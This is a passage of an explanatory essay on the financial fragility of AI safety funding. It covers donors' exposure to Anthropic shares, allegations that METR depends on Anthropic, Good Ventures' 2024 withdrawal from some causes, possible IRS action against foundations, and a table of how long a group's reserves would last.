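Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes. Stan points out that this projection depended on both companies going public, and that independent scrutiny of AI increasingly depends on the value of the companies being scrutinized. If their shares collapse, established donors could lose money at the same time as new ones.

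In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose 80% of their value within two years. A commenter on a draft reported getting an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher. Chen, who co-founded the funding platform Manifund, suspects that both Moskovitz and Tallinn have a lot of money in AI. Tallinn led an early investment round in Anthropic, so the Survival and Flourishing Fund may be a poor backup if Good Ventures' AI investments fail.

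Another commenter suggested that a crash might not matter much, because safety work would be less urgent if AI had stalled. But the companies could also lose their value while AI kept advancing. Chen gives the example of a government shutting down Anthropic in favour of a competitor's model, in which case the money for safety work would disappear.

### Does METR depend on Anthropic?

On September 14, 2026, Bass (2026) posted on X what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances, and asked Congress to investigate. He alleged that Moskovitz had put Anthropic shares into Good Ventures, where they had grown from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months and made up most of the portfolio. He wrote that "the evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll", arguing that Good Ventures' money supports the organisations that fund METR, so METR cannot afford to hurt Anthropic.

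This is partly right, since Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors in Anthropic and Moskovitz was a nonvoting observer on its board. They moved their shares into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally, according to a *New York Times* article that Matrice Jacobine (2026) quotes in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

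It may well be Good Ventures, but the tax figures on ProPublica stop in June 2024, before the transfer. Private foundations have to report their investments in their full returns, so a later return could settle the question. If Good Ventures still had its $7.9 billion from 2024 and added $7.7 billion in Anthropic shares, those shares would make up about 49% of the total, just short of the majority that Bass alleged but still a very large holding in one company.

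The payroll claim is wrong on the available evidence. METR does not take AI companies' money. It received about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which pools money from many philanthropists. Even in Bass's account, the Anthropic shares reach METR only through other organisations. METR's direct tie to the industry is that developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free, and Bass would have made a stronger case by focusing on that.

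METR could also survive a crash for some time on the money its donors have promised, though donors who lost a fortune might not keep their promises.

Indirect ties are common elsewhere in the field. Redwood and Epoch AI both receive large grants from Coefficient. Coefficient has AI investments of its own and has promised future equity from some of them to a malaria charity, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). People also move between the organisations. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes leaving a senior research job at the funder to help design Claude's character. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, joined the company earlier that year.

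Ties like these could bias a group's work. Bass also says the same money pays for alarming warnings about AI, but his argument requires those warnings to help Anthropic's share price. They might, if they led to rules that competitors found harder to meet. But Moskovitz told the *Times* that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing", and a shareholder who only wanted a higher price would be unlikely to ask for that. METR also published its criticism of Anthropic's risk report a month before the company sold shares to the public.

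Neither example rules out subtler bias, such as avoiding a question that might embarrass a donor. The couple could answer some of the suspicion by naming the nonprofit and publishing its AI holdings. Refusing to name it makes the couple easy to criticize and leaves grantees unable to say how much of their funding depends on Anthropic.

### Why Good Ventures left some causes in 2024

In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several causes that together received less than 5% of its yearly grants. It said that rapid expansion had stretched its leaders "too thin", and that the decision was its own, not Open Philanthropy's. It apologised to the groups affected but did not list the causes, which included research on "digital minds" (whether AI systems could deserve moral concern) and, reportedly, the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates.

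Moskovitz explained more fully in an online discussion of *An update from Good Ventures*. He had looked for causes that combined "low conviction" with the "highest pain potential". He worried, for example, that research on digital minds encouraged people to think AI safety was about "Terminator scenarios". He first agreed with a commenter that reputation was one of the main reasons, but retracted this because he thought readers had misunderstood it. He said "PR risk" was too narrow a description because each controversial grant also used up his energy, attention and political influence. He also mentioned "anxiety about potential retribution from our national political work".

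Oliver Habryka, whose organisation runs the forum LessWrong and was among those affected, saw the decision as a blacklist. In the podcast *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, he claims that a project had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts warn that the episode is one-sided. In the online discussion, Moskovitz accepted that there had been "a chilling effect from my decisions" but said he had not intended it.

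Bad publicity doesn't fully explain why Moskovitz dropped some causes. One commenter pointed out that those causes had attracted little negative coverage, while AI risk had attracted a great deal and kept its funding. Moskovitz said that AI safety deserved more of his attention. Banks and caterers readily dropped Huntingdon Life Sciences because they had no particular commitment to animal research. Good Ventures cares about AI safety, so a hostile article probably won't drive it out of the field.

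A group at the edge of the field has less protection. If its work is hard to explain and Moskovitz is only half convinced by it, a small scandal could end its funding. Such decisions can be reversed, though. By October 2025 Good Ventures was again willing to consider funding work on digital minds, along with more right-of-centre work on AI policy.

Berger warned in 2024 that relying so much on one funder was a structural risk. Coefficient Giving has kept expanding since then. Through *Project Tailwind*, it is looking for founders to start new AI safety initiatives, many of which will probably begin with Coefficient as their main funder.

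### What the government could do

The retribution Moskovitz feared in 2024 now seems more plausible. He is one of the largest Democratic donors, and conservative media singled him out in September 2026.

A year earlier, on September 25, 2025, President Trump had signed a memorandum on "organized political violence". He told federal task forces to investigate the organisations and donors behind such violence, and told the Treasury to trace the money. He also told the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes, to make sure that no tax-exempt group was financing political violence, even indirectly. He included "anti-Americanism" and "anti-capitalism" among the ideas he said motivated the violence, but did not include opposition to AI.

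A memorandum cannot create a crime or cancel a charity's tax exemption, but officials could interpret the word "indirectly" too broadly. For example, someone might allege that donors to groups that warn of extinction helped cause the attack on Sam Altman's home. No public evidence supports such a claim, and no official appears to have made it.

In August 2026, the *New York Post* reported, citing three unnamed sources, that aides to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were drafting a plan that could strip left-leaning nonprofits of their tax exemptions and leave them with large bills for back taxes. Alaska Native News' *‘Tomorrow, It Could Be Any of Us’* (2026) names three possible targets from that report: the Council on American-Islamic Relations, the Southern Poverty Law Center and the Open Society Foundations, which George Soros founded. None of them is a significant funder of AI safety.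 As of early December 2026, officials do not appear to have publicly threatened the tax status of any AI safety funder.

Two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Raphael Warnock, opened an inquiry into the reported plan. They pointed out that federal law bars senior executive branch officials from asking the IRS, directly or indirectly, to investigate a particular taxpayer. Their party takes control of Congress in January 2027 and will then be able to subpoena the records that the senators can now only request.

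The IRS cannot normally revoke an exemption overnight:

1. It examines the organisation and has to find a breach of the rules, such as campaigning for a candidate or enriching insiders.
2. It proposes revocation, and the organisation usually has 30 days to take the case to the agency's own appeals office.
3. If the appeal fails, the IRS issues a final notice.
4. The organisation then has 90 days to ask the Tax Court or one of two other federal courts to overrule the agency.

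This can take years, but organisations that the government has formally designated as terrorist lose their exemption automatically and can challenge only the designation. There is no public evidence that the government is considering such a designation for an AI safety funder.

A foundation that lost its tax exemption could keep making grants, but it would have less to give. American private foundations pay a federal tax of 1.39% on investment income, while ordinary corporations pay 21%. On a $1 billion gain from selling shares, the bill would rise from about $14 million to $210 million. Anthropic's new fund has no exemption to lose, because Anthropic set it up as an ordinary limited liability company.

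The IRS could do damage without issuing a final notice. Examiners can demand years of records, and a cautious foundation might stop making controversial grants while it waits for the result. Smaller donors might also stay away. Many of the scientists on the 2003 grant list changed what they wrote or studied, even though they kept all their funding.

### How long a group would last

A group that loses its main funder can survive on its reserves while it looks for another. Suppose it raises and spends $3 million a year and has $1.5 million in reserve. If it loses a funder that provides 70% of its income, it will be short $2.1 million a year, and its reserves will last about 8.6 months.

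The table shows how many months the same group would last with different reserves and a larger or smaller main funder, if it kept spending at the same rate.

| Share of income from the main funder | $750,000 in reserve | $1.5 million in reserve | $3 million in reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 12.0 | 24.0 |
| 70% | 4.3 | 8.6 | 17.1 |
| 90% | 3.3 | 6.7 | 13.3 |

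Doubling its reserve would double the time an organization could keep operating after losing its main funder. Cutting that funder's share from 70% to 35% would do the same, but finding new donors to give more than $1 million a year is usually harder than saving part of a good year's income.

The group could also last 12 months instead of 8.6 by immediately cutting its budget by a fifth, though severance pay would offset some of the gain. A final year's grant from the departing funder would help much more, extending the total to almost 21 months.

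These figures assume that the other donors stay. If a second funder providing 15% of the income lost its money in the same crash, the group would run out of money in about seven months. It would also be competing for grants with every other group that had lost the same funders. The Astralis Foundation's offer of $10 million, with most grants no larger than $2 million, would cover little of what they needed.
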